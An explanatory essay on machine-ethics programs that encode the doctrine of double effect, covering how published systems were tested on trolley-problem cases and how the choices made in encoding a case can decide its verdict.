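# Trolley problems as the test of machines that reason by double effect

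## What is a double-effect reasoner, and what would it mean to validate one?

The doctrine of double effect is the principle in moral philosophy that a person pursuing a good end may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen but unintended side effect, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. Histories usually start with Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that people may defend themselves with force that kills the attacker, so long as they do not intend the killing. Catholic moralists later turned the idea into a list of conditions, and doctors and judges have since used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who invoked it in a 1997 US Supreme Court decision to defend giving dying patients painkillers that might shorten their lives.

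Machine ethics is the branch of computer science that tries to build moral constraints into programs, and several groups in the field have written double effect as code. A double-effect reasoner takes a formal description of a situation and an action, and returns whether double effect permits the action. Its designers usually test it on a trolley suite, which is a handful of imagined runaway-trolley accidents, each with a verdict (permissible or impermissible) that the testers count as correct. How much a good score proves depends on what the doctrine requires, what the designers feed into the program, and what "correct" means.

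### The conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints two traditional lists of conditions, one from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* and one that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. The wording differs a little but the substance is the same. An agent may perform an action that has a good and a bad effect if four things hold together:

1. The act condition: the act is good, or at least indifferent, in itself.
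2. The intention condition: the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The means condition: the bad effect is not what produces the good effect.
4. The proportion condition: the good effect is weighty enough to justify allowing the bad one.

The intention and means conditions overlap. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) defines what people strictly intend as both the ends they aim at and the means they choose, so by this definition a harm that serves as a means is already an intended harm. Foot also distinguished intended deaths from foreseen ones by considering what the agent would do if the victim survived. If a tram driver steers towards a man on a narrow track and the man survives by finding a foothold on the side of the tunnel, the driver does not then try to kill him. But if a judge has an innocent man hanged to calm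 a mob and the hanging fails, the judge must find another way to kill him.

Many modern accounts add a duty to minimize the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. This duty never applies in the standard trolley cases, because each offers exactly two options.

### Switch and footbridge

Two cases appear in nearly every trolley suite. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, described both in the form that philosophers still use.

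In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get clear in time. Its brakes have failed and its driver has fainted. A bystander next to the track can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one workman who cannot get clear either. If the bystander does nothing, the five will die. Thomson concluded in 1985 that the bystander may throw the switch.

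In the footbridge case, someone is standing on a bridge over a trolley track. An out-of-control trolley is heading towards five workmen on the track just past the bridge. The person on the bridge is an expert on trolleys and knows one sure way to stop this one: drop a very heavy weight in its path. The only such weight available is a very fat man leaning over the railing. A small shove would send him onto the track, where the trolley would hit him, kill him and stop. Everyone Thomson had asked about this case said that the shove would be wrong.

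The switch case meets each condition when checked by hand. Throwing a switch is harmless in itself, so the act condition holds. The bystander wants the trolley off the main track and would be glad if the lone workman escaped, so the intention condition holds. The five are safe as soon as the trolley leaves their track, and the workman's later death contributes nothing to saving them, so the means condition holds. Saving five lives when one is lost satisfies the proportion condition, so the act is permissible.

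On the footbridge the numbers are identical, so proportion cannot separate the cases. What separates them is the role of the one who dies. Thomson suggested a test for this: imagine that this person had gone out of existence just before the agent acted, and see whether the agent could still have saved the five. Without the lone workman, throwing the switch works as well as ever. Without the fat man there is nothing to stop the trolley. The plan needs him, the means condition fails, and the verdict is that the act is impermissible. (Thomson thought the test too simple, partly because of a variant in which the side track loops back to the five.)

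Two steps in that derivation are more open to dispute than they look, and one is the act condition. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) count pushing as neutral in itself. Thomson held that toppling someone off a footbridge infringes a right of his even if he lands unhurt. A designer who took that view could classify the push as wrong in itself, and it would then fail the act condition before the question of means came up.

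The other weak step is the claim that the man's death is the means. The person on the bridge needs only a heavy body on the rails, and the plan would work just as well if the man survived the collision. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. It is hard to say why a death counts as intended when the agent needs only something that comes with it. Foot mocked this kind of excuse with a story about potholers who dynamite a fat man out of a cave mouth and say they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. She granted that defenders of the doctrine would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear resolution has emerged. The textbook reading of the footbridge case treats being hit by the trolley and dying as one harm.

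### From philosophy to computer science

Foot and Thomson did not devise these cases to confirm double effect. In her paper on abortion, Foot compares a tram driver, who may steer towards one man to spare five, with a judge, who may not frame one man to spare five, and asks whether double effect best explains the difference. She had once thought it did, but now preferred the explanation that duties not to injure people are stricter than duties to help them. The driver must injure someone either way, while the judge would be injuring one person to help others.

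Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, then challenged Foot's explanation with a new case. The trolley's driver has died of shock, and a passenger can turn the trolley. If the passenger does nothing, he merely fails to help the five, so on Foot's principle he may not turn it. Thomson expected that anyone who thought the driver may turn the trolley would think the passenger may too. According to Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson's paper also introduced the footbridge case, which removed the complications of having a judge or a doctor as the agent. In all of this work, the verdict on a case served as evidence, and failure to accommodate it counted against a principle.

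Trolley cases reached programmers through surveys. Marc Hauser, a psychologist, and John Mikhail, a legal scholar, each put the cases to large and varied groups of people and found widely shared answers that fitted double effect. Based on these findings, Pereira and Saptawijaya chose double effect as the rule for their program in a 2007 conference paper, *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, and ran the program on six cases from Mikhail's work. This reversed the roles, since the principle was fixed in advance and the verdicts were used to test the program. Berreby and colleagues credit Foot with putting the doctrine forward, although her paper ends up preferring a rival to it.

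### The reasoner as a function

Whatever language its designers use, a double-effect reasoner can be pictured as a function that takes the action under review and four other kinds of input. The facts describe who and what is where. The causal rules specify what follows from what, for instance that a trolley kills anyone on the stretch of track it enters. The values specify which acts are wrong in themselves and how good or bad each outcome is. The goal is what the agent is trying to achieve. Together these four inputs make up the encoding of a case. The function returns a verdict and, if the verdict is negative, the condition that failed.

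Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, write the function as DDE(Γ, σ, *a*, α, *t*, *H*), where Γ is the background knowledge, σ the situation, *a* the agent, α the action, *t* the time, and *H* the horizon, the last moment whose effects count. A separate value function assigns −1 to every death and 0 to everything else. The program works out the action's effects, then checks that no rule forbids the action, that the net value clears a threshold, that the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, and that no bad effect is a means to a good one. Their informal version of the doctrine also requires that the agent would rather not have to act at all. They left this clause out of the program because it needs a kind of counterfactual reasoning that they put off to later work.

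The means test, which decides whether a harm is a means, closely resembles Thomson's vanishing person. The test deletes from the description every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it no longer follows, the harm was a means.

The agent's goal has to be a separate input, because the same movement can be permissible for one agent and impermissible for another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars, each of which must hit either a dog or a human. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Under double effect, only the other car acts permissibly. The outcomes and available actions are the same for both cars, so only their goals can distinguish them in the encoding.

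It is also useful to check which condition failed, as well as the verdict. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulation, the push violates only the means condition. Their program derives the agent's intentions from an obligation to save the people on the track, and that obligation does not imply an intention to kill the man. Berreby and colleagues analyze the push by hand and find that it violates both the means condition and the intention condition. A trolley suite that records only "impermissible" would mark both analyses correct, though they disagree about whether the agent intends the death.

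### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a program meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification is right for the purpose. A program can pass verification but fail validation, and *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) works through an example from outside double effect.

A care robot brings a competent adult patient her medicine, and she refuses it. The robot follows rules that derive a level of risk from the severity of her illness and her mental condition. If the risk is low, it accepts the refusal. If the risk is medium, it tries again later, and if the risk is high, it tries again at once. Dyoub and Lisi break these rules down into twelve simple ones and check them for gaps, contradictions, circularity and redundancy. They find none, so the rules pass verification.

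They then compare the rules with a reference model that represents what experts in the field would want. Unlike the robot's rules, the reference model includes the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The robot's rules allow a patient at low immediate risk to skip any drug, but under the reference model the robot should come back if the long-term consequences are medium or high. A search for contradictions could not have found this omission, because the rules are consistent without the missing factor.

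Adding it did not finish the job. The rules work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and the reference model sets a minimum degree for the conclusion in each of two test situations. One conclusion reached 0.72 against a required 0.70. The other, that the robot should try again later, reached only 0.64 and failed. (By the paper's own formula the last rule's certainty of 0.80 should lower that figure further, to about 0.51.)

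The means test in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's reasoner has both kinds of problem on a small scale. As printed, the formula keeps the statements that mention the harm's participants and removes the rest, the reverse of what the accompanying text describes. That is a matter for verification, and the running program presumably does not share the error. The deeper problem remains even when the formula is correct. If someone hits a window with a bat and the window breaks, the test removes every statement about the bat and the window. That leaves no window to break, so the test classes the hit as a means. This answer is right, but by the same reasoning dust on the window would also be a means of breaking it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that in cases like this, where both events involve the same object, the definition still works but the intuition behind it fails.

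### Three things validation could establish

Validation needs a standard from outside the program. Dyoub and Lisi list ordinary people's moral views, experts in the field and the law as possible sources. They observe that most work on implementing machine ethics is evaluated only informally or not at all. Choosing a standard for a double-effect reasoner also means choosing between three quite different claims.

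One claim is that the program matches people's judgements. Pereira and Saptawijaya set out to show this, and they define appropriate moral decisions as the ones most people make in keeping with double effect. The evidence for this claim is survey data, and a program that matches it might be a good model of moral psychology.

Another claim is that the program's verdicts are right. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of university course notes on moral psychology, distinguishes two questions. The first is the ethical question of why the driver may turn the trolley while a surgeon may not cut up a healthy man for his organs, and the second is the psychological question of why people judge that way. In 2008 Thomson reversed her position and argued that the bystander may not turn the trolley. If her later view is right, a reasoner that permits the bystander to turn it gives the wrong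 verdict, even though most people agree with it.

The remaining claim is that an agent using the reasoner behaves acceptably in deployment. The reasoner is only one component of such an agent. Others must turn camera images or messages into an encoding, work out which actions are available, and carry out the chosen one. This part of the field still uses trolley cases. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make a sequence of decisions, takes Foot's and Thomson's cases as part of its philosophical background. *CORDA* (2026) gives language models the footbridge case as a written prompt, in one version with a ranked list of moral rules to follow, and scores a refusal to answer as a choice to let the trolley run on. But a written prompt, much like an encoding, already supplies the facts and the options.

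Showing that one of these claims is true does not show that the others are. A delivery robot whose reasoner gets every trolley case right can still run over a pedestrian that its sensors missed. Another robot might work for years without harming anyone, even though its reasoner would approve of pushing the fat man off the footbridge, because it never faces that choice.

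## How have the published systems been tested?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test is one of the better documented, because they published the values they used, the number of formulae and the running times. Their cases came from a 2007 study by Hauser, Mikhail and three colleagues, which used 19 trolley problems and described four in detail. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated the first two, versions of the switch and footbridge cases.

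### Two cases from start to finish

The encoding uses the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a list of events and their effects. The trolley starts on the main track at time 0 and advances one position per time step. Two people, P1 and P2, stand at positions 4 and 5, in place of the usual five workmen. In the switch case, the trolley can leave the main track at position 3, and a third person, P3, stands at position 3 of the side track. In the push case, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto position 3 of the main track, where the trolley hits P3 and stops. The encoding uses 39 formulae for the switch case and 38 for the push case.

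Each death counts as −1 and everything else as 0, and the net value must exceed a threshold, γ, of 0.5. The designers wrote in the obligation to save P1 and P2 by hand. They say the program would ideally derive this obligation from something more basic, but they point out that experimenters also explicitly tell their subjects to save the group.

The program's conditions are F1 (the action is not forbidden), F2 (the net value exceeds γ), F3a (the agent intends some good effect), F3b (the agent intends no bad effect) and F4 (no bad effect is a means to a good one). F3a also requires that F2 still holds without the other good effects.

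Both actions pass F1, F3a and F3b. F3b only requires that the prover cannot derive an intention to harm from the formulae, so a malicious action would also pass it if the encoding left out the motive.

F2 needs more care. For each moment after the action, it adds up the values of the states that the action starts and subtracts the values of the states that the action ends:

Σ (values of states started − values of states ended) > γ, summed over every moment from *t* + 1 to *H*.

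Throwing the switch starts one bad state, the death of P3, which contributes −1 at each moment. It is less clear how the two saved lives count. Being alive has no positive value, since everything except death is worth 0. Nor does the switch end the deaths of P1 and P2, because they are still alive when the agent throws it. A literal reading of F2 therefore leaves the saved lives out of the sum, so the total is −1 per moment and the switch fails, as the push does.

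The published result follows only if a prevented death counts as a death that the action ends. The sum for each moment is then −1 − (−2) = +1, which is above 0.5. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not state this step, but their other choices are consistent with it. They ran each simulation with and without the action, as a comparison of deaths requires. F3a needs the same reading, because with these values the only possible good effect is the removal of a bad one. They also say that the number of people on the main track does not matter as long as it is greater than one. With one person the sum would be −1 + 1 = 0, which fails, and with two it is 1, which passes.

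The push also comes to +1 per moment, so F2 does not distinguish the two cases. F2 repeats the sum for every moment, so the total grows with the horizon. A net gain of one life counts as 4 over four moments and as 6 over six, so a threshold of 5 would block the action with the shorter horizon and permit it with the longer one. A longer horizon therefore weakens F2 whenever the net benefit lasts, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe it as giving a stronger version of the doctrine. Neither of their cases could show this, because both clear the threshold of 0.5 in a single moment.

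Only F4 separates the two cases. The harm in both is the death of P3, so the means test deletes every formula that mentions P3 and checks whether P1 and P2 still survive. In the switch case, the trolley, the switch and both tracks remain. The trolley still turns off and P1 and P2 survive, so the death is a side effect. In the push case, the test also deletes the push, because its formula mentions P3. Nothing is left at position 3 to stop the trolley, which hits P1 at time 4 and P2 at time 5. P1 and P2 no longer survive, so the death was a means and the push fails F4.

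The program took about 4.2 seconds in total to reach its two verdicts. The switch simulation took 0.591 seconds without the action and 1.116 seconds with it, and the push simulation took 0.602 and 0.801 seconds. Checking F1, F3a and F3b for both cases took another 0.57 seconds, and checking F4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 for the push. These times are little help in predicting how the program would perform on larger problems, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency trouble eventually, because no procedure can settle every question in a logic this expressive. They posted their axioms and theorem prover online so that others could repeat the run.

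The test shows that these definitions, applied to these encodings, give the two expected verdicts. The designers knew both verdicts beforehand, and they call their definition of means far from perfect but good enough for a first attempt. The third problem that the 2007 study described in detail would have been a more informative test. The designers say that the action in it uses harm as a means but that most philosophers and survey respondents permit it. They discuss this problem and a variant of the doctrine that was proposed to handle it, but they did not simulate the problem.

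They also suggest a much wider use for the reasoner, as a layer that checks whether another AI system complies with double effect. That system could be a planner or even a neural network, if it reveals its intentions and the actions it is prohibited from taking. They offer two preliminary sketches of this use but do not test it.

### Six cases and a rock

Ten years earlier, Pereira and Saptawijaya had run a larger suite. Their six cases from Mikhail's work include the switch case (which they call Bystander) and the footbridge case, and the other four all involve a switch:

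- Loop Track: the switch sends the trolley onto a side loop, where a heavy man slows it down. The expected verdict is impermissible.
- Man-in-front: the side track holds a heavy object that slows the trolley, and a man is standing in front of it. The expected verdict is permissible.
- Drop Man: the switch drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path. The expected verdict is impermissible.
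- Collapse Bridge: the switch collapses a footbridge into the trolley's path while a man is standing on it. The expected verdict is permissible.

This is a better test than the switch and footbridge cases alone, partly because a crude rule such as "switches are fine, pushing is not" gets those two right but fails on Loop Track and Drop Man. The new cases also come in close pairs. The agent's movement and the number of deaths are the same in Loop Track and Man-in-front, but in Loop Track the man is the heavy object, and in Man-in-front he is standing in front of one.

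The program matched all six verdicts. A program that guessed yes or no at random would do this one time in 64. A bigger worry than luck is that the designers already had Mikhail's answers and modelled each case separately.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also tested how flexible their moral rule was by writing four variants of Footbridge and Loop Track in which a rock could stop the trolley in place of the man. These variants are the closest any of these projects came to held-out cases, meaning cases the designers had not seen when they fixed their definitions. In one variant, either a man or a rock is next to the agent on the bridge. In one possible outcome, the agent has a rock to push but lets five people die anyway. The designers did not want the program to rank that outcome highest, so they replaced the part that ranks permissible outcomes. The new version discards any outcome in which people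 die while a rock is available.

The fix is hard to object to, since nobody should let five people die to spare a rock. But the program's success on that variant is no longer evidence about the original rule, because a held-out case is a test only until someone changes the program to fit it.

*Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012), a later paper by the same group, added probabilities to the switch, footbridge and loop cases. In its version of the switch case, each of the five people has a 0.6 chance of getting help. A person without help is certain to die, and a person with help has a 0.4 chance of dying. Each person's risk of death is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The expected number of deaths is 3.2, and if the five risks are independent, the chance that all five die is about 11 percent.

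The earlier surveys do not settle how the program should judge a case in which the five might escape, because their respondents judged a version in which the five certainly could not. Han and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves to illustrate the method, and state that they are not proposing an ethics to be built into machines.

They also put the footbridge case before an imaginary jury. The jurors know that the man from the bridge died and that someone saw the agent there, but nobody saw a push. The evidence concerns whether the agent was running in a hurry and whether the bridge was slippery. The standard for a correct answer here comes partly from the law. In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, a 2015 summary of the group's work, Saptawijaya and Pereira explain that the program returns a guilty verdict only if the probability of an intentional push is at least 0.95,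 their threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The 2015 summary also covers two military cases, terror bombing and tactical bombing. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, whereas a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The program distinguishes the two by checking whether the goal would still have come about without the harm. Saptawijaya and Pereira say they took examples like these ready-made from the philosophical literature, and they present the work as proof that such modelling is possible.

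### Logic programs, robots and planners

Berreby and colleagues put the switch and the push into a single model in 2015. Five people stand on the main track, one on the side track and one on a bridge, and the program must choose exactly one of the two actions. Its rules permit only the switch. They cite Mikhail and an article by the philosopher Peter Singer for the expected verdicts.

They also report a check that needs no survey. When they swap the numbers of people on the two tracks, the switch becomes impermissible, as the proportion condition requires. The program then has no permissible action, because the push is still ruled out and doing nothing is not among its options.

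In 2016, Bentzen, at the Technical University of Denmark, applied a formal semantics for double effect to a robot dilemma that Alan Winfield and colleagues had studied. In this semantics, an action is permissible exactly when a certain formula is true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that it came without a working program.

Bentzen then helped to build HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that lets a robot judge the same situation by several moral principles. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) applied three of these principles to three dilemmas. The principles were double effect; utilitarianism, which permits only the options with the best total outcome; and a Pareto principle, which rules out an option only if some alternative is better in one respect and no worse in any other.

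The trolley dilemma was the ordinary switch case. HERA gives survival a positive value, so its sum includes +5 for the five people who live and −1 for the man who dies, for a total of 4. In the second dilemma, an overloaded boat will sink with all four people aboard unless the crew throw the biggest one into the sea. In the third, a care robot gets an elderly man to exercise by falsely telling him that the robot will be junked if he doesn't.

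Under double effect, HERA permitted throwing the switch and throwing the man overboard, and it forbade the lie. The boat verdict looks odd beside the footbridge case, but HERA counts something as an effect of an action only if it would not have happened otherwise. The big man would have drowned anyway, so his death is not an effect of throwing him overboard. His death is not a means either, since the others would be just as safe if he survived in the water. HERA forbade the lie because the false belief, which has a negative value, is what motivates the exercise.

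Lindner and colleagues say they chose the three principles because these disagree about the three dilemmas. They aimed to show that HERA can represent this disagreement, and the demonstration does. They did not compare the results with a list of expected verdicts, so the results do not show that HERA got three out of three right. HERA also gives no double-effect verdict on whether a robot may refrain from acting, because refraining has no direct consequences to assess in these models.

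Two years later, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended the approach from single actions to whole plans. Their definitions permit pulling the lever in the switch case but forbid the push, both because it uses the man's death as a means and because the designers had classed pushing as bad in itself. Berreby and colleagues had classed pushing as neutral, but they also reached the expected verdict.

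The means test is much harder to apply to plans, and Lindner and colleagues explain why with an example. A plan turns on an electric light and lights a candle to make an object visible. Removing the light from one source changes nothing, because the other still illuminates the room. The test has to remove the light from both to show that lighting the room was a means to seeing the object.

A reasoner may therefore have to try every combination of the steps that produce a given effect. Ten such steps give more than a thousand combinations. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan against double effect is co-NP-complete, so computer scientists generally believe that no method can do it quickly for every plan. The agent in a trolley case performs only one action, so passing the suite doesn't show how well the means test handles a plan of twenty steps.

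| System | Cases | Source of expected verdicts | Result under double effect | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2007 | Six trolley cases, plus variants with a rock | Mikhail's survey summary; the designers for the variants | All matched, after a change to the ranking rule for one variant | None |
| Berreby and colleagues, 2015 | Switch and push, plus the switch with numbers reversed | Singer and Mikhail | Matched; reversed switch forbidden | None; new dilemmas planned |
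| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017 | Switch and push | Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues | Matched; the push fails F4 only | None; 17 of the study's 19 problems unused |
| HERA, by Lindner and colleagues, 2017 | Switch, boat and lying robot | None set | Switch and boat permitted, lie forbidden | None |
| Action plans, by Lindner and colleagues, 2019 | Switch and footbridge | Common intuitions about the two cases | Matched; the push fails on two counts | None |

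These five projects cover eight different dilemmas, not counting variants, and six of the eight are on Mikhail's list. The expected verdicts overlap just as heavily. Mikhail co-wrote the 2007 study that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used, and his survey summary supplied verdicts to two of the other projects. Agreement among several programs on the switch and footbridge cases is therefore much weaker evidence than several independent confirmations. If the survey verdicts were wrong or unstable, all of these programs would have matched the same mistake.

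In each project, the designers also encoded the cases themselves. None of them asked someone who did not know the program's rules to encode a written case, and none collected new human judgements to compare with the program's output. The human data came from published studies, whose answers the designers could consult while they worked.

### A field without a shared benchmark

All of these systems date from 2019 or earlier, and much of the field has since moved to other methods. *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, 2026) describes a shift from logic-based programs, which dominated in the early 2000s, towards reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Other researchers test the moral judgements of large language models, mostly outside the community that calls its work machine ethics.

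Testing habits have changed less. Dennis and colleagues write that machine ethics has mostly explored design questions and checked the answers with small prototypes. They cite a survey of implementations by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues that describes the field as one of toy examples. Researchers who did evaluate their systems tended to verify how well a program implemented a particular moral theory, some with formal verification and others with an ethical version of the Turing test. They paid less attention to validation, which means checking whether the theory was the right one for the job.

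A few groups have tried to build common test sets. One crowd-sourced a small collection of dilemmas in 2018, but left them in ordinary prose that a program could not use directly and did not assess how useful each one was. Another published dilemmas for an eldercare robot in 2022, but these also still need translating into a usable form. Researchers in reinforcement learning got further because they need training data anyway. They have produced fifteen text-based adventure games with moral annotations and a simulated smart grid in which programs learn to distribute energy ethically. As far as Dennis and colleagues know, nobody outside the original teams uses any of these sets.

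They contrast this with automated theorem proving, which has a shared library called Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers. Some double-effect reasoners are built on theorem provers. The prover can be tested on a standard collection of problems that the prover's designers did not write, but no such collection exists for the moral definitions added to it.

Collecting more dilemmas would not close this gap. Language-model researchers already have large sets, including *DailyDilemmas*, which has 1,360 everyday conflicts, each with two possible actions. Its dilemmas were deliberately chosen to have no definitive right answer, so the set can show a model's preferences but not whether its verdicts are correct. A double-effect reasoner also could not run the set until someone encoded each story in its formal language, and a reasoner that uses a different language would need a new encoding. For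 example, HERA could not use the 39 formulae of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's switch case, because it needs a network of causes and effects.

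## How far can the description of a case be fitted to the expected answer?

The footbridge story takes about a hundred words of ordinary English, and it leaves a lot open. Someone can tell it without deciding whether pushing people is wrong in itself, or whether the man's death and the stopping of the trolley are one event or two. A double-effect reasoner can't run until both questions have an answer, and the person who writes the encoding has to supply it. That person makes at least five choices that the story does not settle:

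- whether the act is bad in itself
- how finely to divide the facts (for instance, whether "on the track and dead" is one fact or two)
- what each outcome is worth, and what total the action has to reach
- how to state the agent's goal
- at what moment the story ends

In the published tests, the people who made these choices already knew the expected verdict, which could influence even honest choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Its example is an agent who turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Some people will say that this agent intends the workman's death, but that a bystander who turns the trolley to save five people only foresees it. The death plays the same causal role in both cases, so their moral judgement has shaped their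 description. An encoder who thinks the push is wrong could likewise record the man's death as a means and sincerely believe that this is just a fact about the case.

### The closeness problem

Philosophers were arguing about how finely to divide the facts of a case before anyone wrote double effect as code. Traditional Catholic teaching uses the doctrine to forbid a surgeon from crushing an unborn child's skull to save a woman who will otherwise die in labour, because the surgeon would directly intend the child's death. Foot reports an objection by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that the death is not strictly a means to saving the mother, since the surgeon only needs the skull to be narrower.

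Foot thought this reading would make nonsense of the doctrine, and she gave two answers to it. One was that the crushing and the death may be a single event under two descriptions, in which case nobody can aim at one and not the other. The other was that even if they are two events, they are much too close for the doctrine to separate them. She then asked what the criterion of closeness was supposed to be, but left the question aside.

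Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, tried to find a criterion by asking what agents would have done if their beliefs had been different. Take the terror bomber and the tactical bomber, whose target here is a factory. Each has to say whether he would have called off the raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. Bennett showed that the answer depends on what else changes along with that belief:

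- If nothing else changes, neither man calls off the raid. The terror bomber still believes that morale will fall.
- If everything causally connected with the deaths changes too, both men call it off. The tactical bomber now infers that the factory will survive, because he thinks that bombs that destroy it are bound to kill civilians.
- If only the later effects of the deaths change, the terror bomber calls off his raid and the tactical bomber goes ahead.

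Only the last reading separates the two men, so Bennett adopted it. But he found that it also excuses the terror bomber, who needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" only long enough for people to believe they are dead. His plan would have worked just as well if they had all come back to life after the war, so by this test he does not intend their deaths. The surgeon does not intend the child's death either.

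Bennett looked for a way to block these results and found none. He wrote that nobody had explained what "too close" meant or why closeness should matter morally. He also rejected the argument that crushing the skull is the same act as killing the child. A man's pulling a trigger may be the same act as his killing his wife, but he can intend to pull the trigger without intending to kill her. Bennett was inclined to conclude that no clear theory of "intended as a means" will match people's beliefs about particular cases.

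Bennett considered a suggestion from the philosopher Gilbert Harman that matters a good deal for programs. Harman suggested that an agent who expects two effects, but has only ever thought of them as a single effect, should not count as intending one without the other. Bennett thought this gave little help with people, since anyone can separate the effects by thinking of the distinction once, even as a fantasy. But a program that reasons from a fixed list of facts cannot draw new distinctions, so the person who encodes the case determines which effects it treats as one.

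McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, writes that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if a means includes only what the plan strictly needs. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, had already responded to this problem by redefining the doctrine. His version also counts against choices in which the agent directly intends to affect someone and this harms the person, whether or not the agent intends the harm. It therefore counts against pushing the man, because the pusher intends him to be in the trolley's path, even if the pusher does not intend his death.

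Quinn's version also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others also involves himself directly, although defenders of double effect usually present his death as a side effect. Quinn allowed direct involvement but required a larger benefit to offset it, so a program based on his version would need a number for how much larger.

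### Four encodings of one push

Lindner and colleagues printed their encodings of both trolley cases in full, so anyone can change a line and work out the new verdict by hand. Their version of the footbridge case has two variables. "Man" is either "onBridge" or "deadOnTrack", and "men", which stands for the five workers, is either "alive" or "dead". The action "push" changes the man from "onBridge" to "deadOnTrack". An event called "advance" happens by itself one step later and kills the five if the man is still on the bridge. The agent's goal is for the five to be alive.

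The values are 5 if the five live and −5 if they die, and 1 if the man is on the bridge and −1 if he is dead on the track. The action also has its own value, which is −1 for pushing and 0 for pulling the lever in the switch case.

Two of their definitions do most of the work. Under Definition 5, a fact is a means to the goal if the plan achieves the goal, but would no longer achieve it once that fact was deleted from the effects of some of the plan's actions. Under Definition 7, a plan is permissible if it meets five conditions:

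1. No action in the plan has a negative value.
2. The goal includes something with a positive value.
3. The goal includes nothing with a negative value.
4. No harmful fact that holds at the end is a means to the goal.
5. The values of all the facts in the final state add up to more than 0.

The push fails condition 1 because its own value is −1. It also fails condition 4, because the man's death is a means of saving the five. Deleting "deadOnTrack" from the effects of the push leaves the man on the bridge, since the variable has only one other value. The trolley then kills the five.

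The counterfactual in this calculation is that the man never left the bridge, rather than that he survived the collision. The encoding can't represent a living man on the track, so Definition 5 can't separate his death from his position.

An encoder could easily separate the man's death from his position. Suppose one variable records where he is (bridge or track, each worth 0) and another records whether he is alive (1) or dead (−1). The push moves him to the track and kills him, and "advance" kills the five only if he is still on the bridge. The story and the number of deaths are the same as before. But if his death is deleted, he is still on the track and still stops the trolley, so the five survive and his death was not a means. His position was a means, because the five would die without it, but condition 4 covers only harmful facts and his position is worth 0.

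With two possible values for the push and two ways of dividing the facts, there are four encodings:

| | Position and death fused in one fact | Position and death split into two facts |
|---|---|---|
| Push is bad in itself (−1) | Forbidden: bad act, and the death is a means | Forbidden: only because of the label on the act |
| Push is neutral (0) | Forbidden: only because the death is a means | Permitted: final value 5 − 1 = 4 |

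Conditions 2, 3 and 5 hold in all four cells. The goal is always that the five are alive, which is worth 5, and the final state always adds up to 4. The definition of double effect does not change either. The published encoding is the top left cell, which forbids the push for two separate reasons. The encoder supplied both reasons, although having two makes this cell seem the safest. The top right cell gives the expected verdict for a reason that has little to do with double effect, since a program that only checked actions against a list of bad ones would reach the same verdict.

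The switch case can be encoded in the same four ways. The published version has a neutral lever and a separate fact for the man's death, so it belongs in the bottom right cell, where the definitions permit the action. Suppose an encoder instead writes a single fact, "trolley diverted and man dead", and makes it the direct effect of pulling the lever. Deleting that fact leaves the trolley on the main track, so the five die and the man's death counts as a means. The definitions then forbid pulling the lever. Giving the lever a value of −1 would also be enough by itself to make pulling it forbidden. The switch and the footbridge therefore get the same verdict in every cell, and the published verdicts differ because the two published encodings come from opposite corners of the table.

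A defender could reply that the cases deserve different encodings. In the switch case, the trolley leaves the main track well before it reaches the man, so the rescue and the death are plainly separate. On the footbridge, the collision that stops the trolley also kills him. This difference may well justify fusing the two facts in the footbridge case and splitting them in the switch case. But the encoder then needs a general rule for when to fuse two facts, which Lindner and colleagues do not give. Such a rule would answer Foot's question about closeness.

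One could also reply that the split encoding understates the harm to the man, because being in front of a runaway trolley is bad even for someone who survives. An encoder who agrees can assign −1 to the man's position on the track. The final state still has a positive total, 3, but the position is now a harmful fact and a means, so the definitions forbid the push. This comes close to Quinn's view without changing the definitions. However, the verdict would then depend on the sign of a number that could be very small, since condition 4 depends only on whether a value is below 0 and −0.01 would have the same effect as −1.

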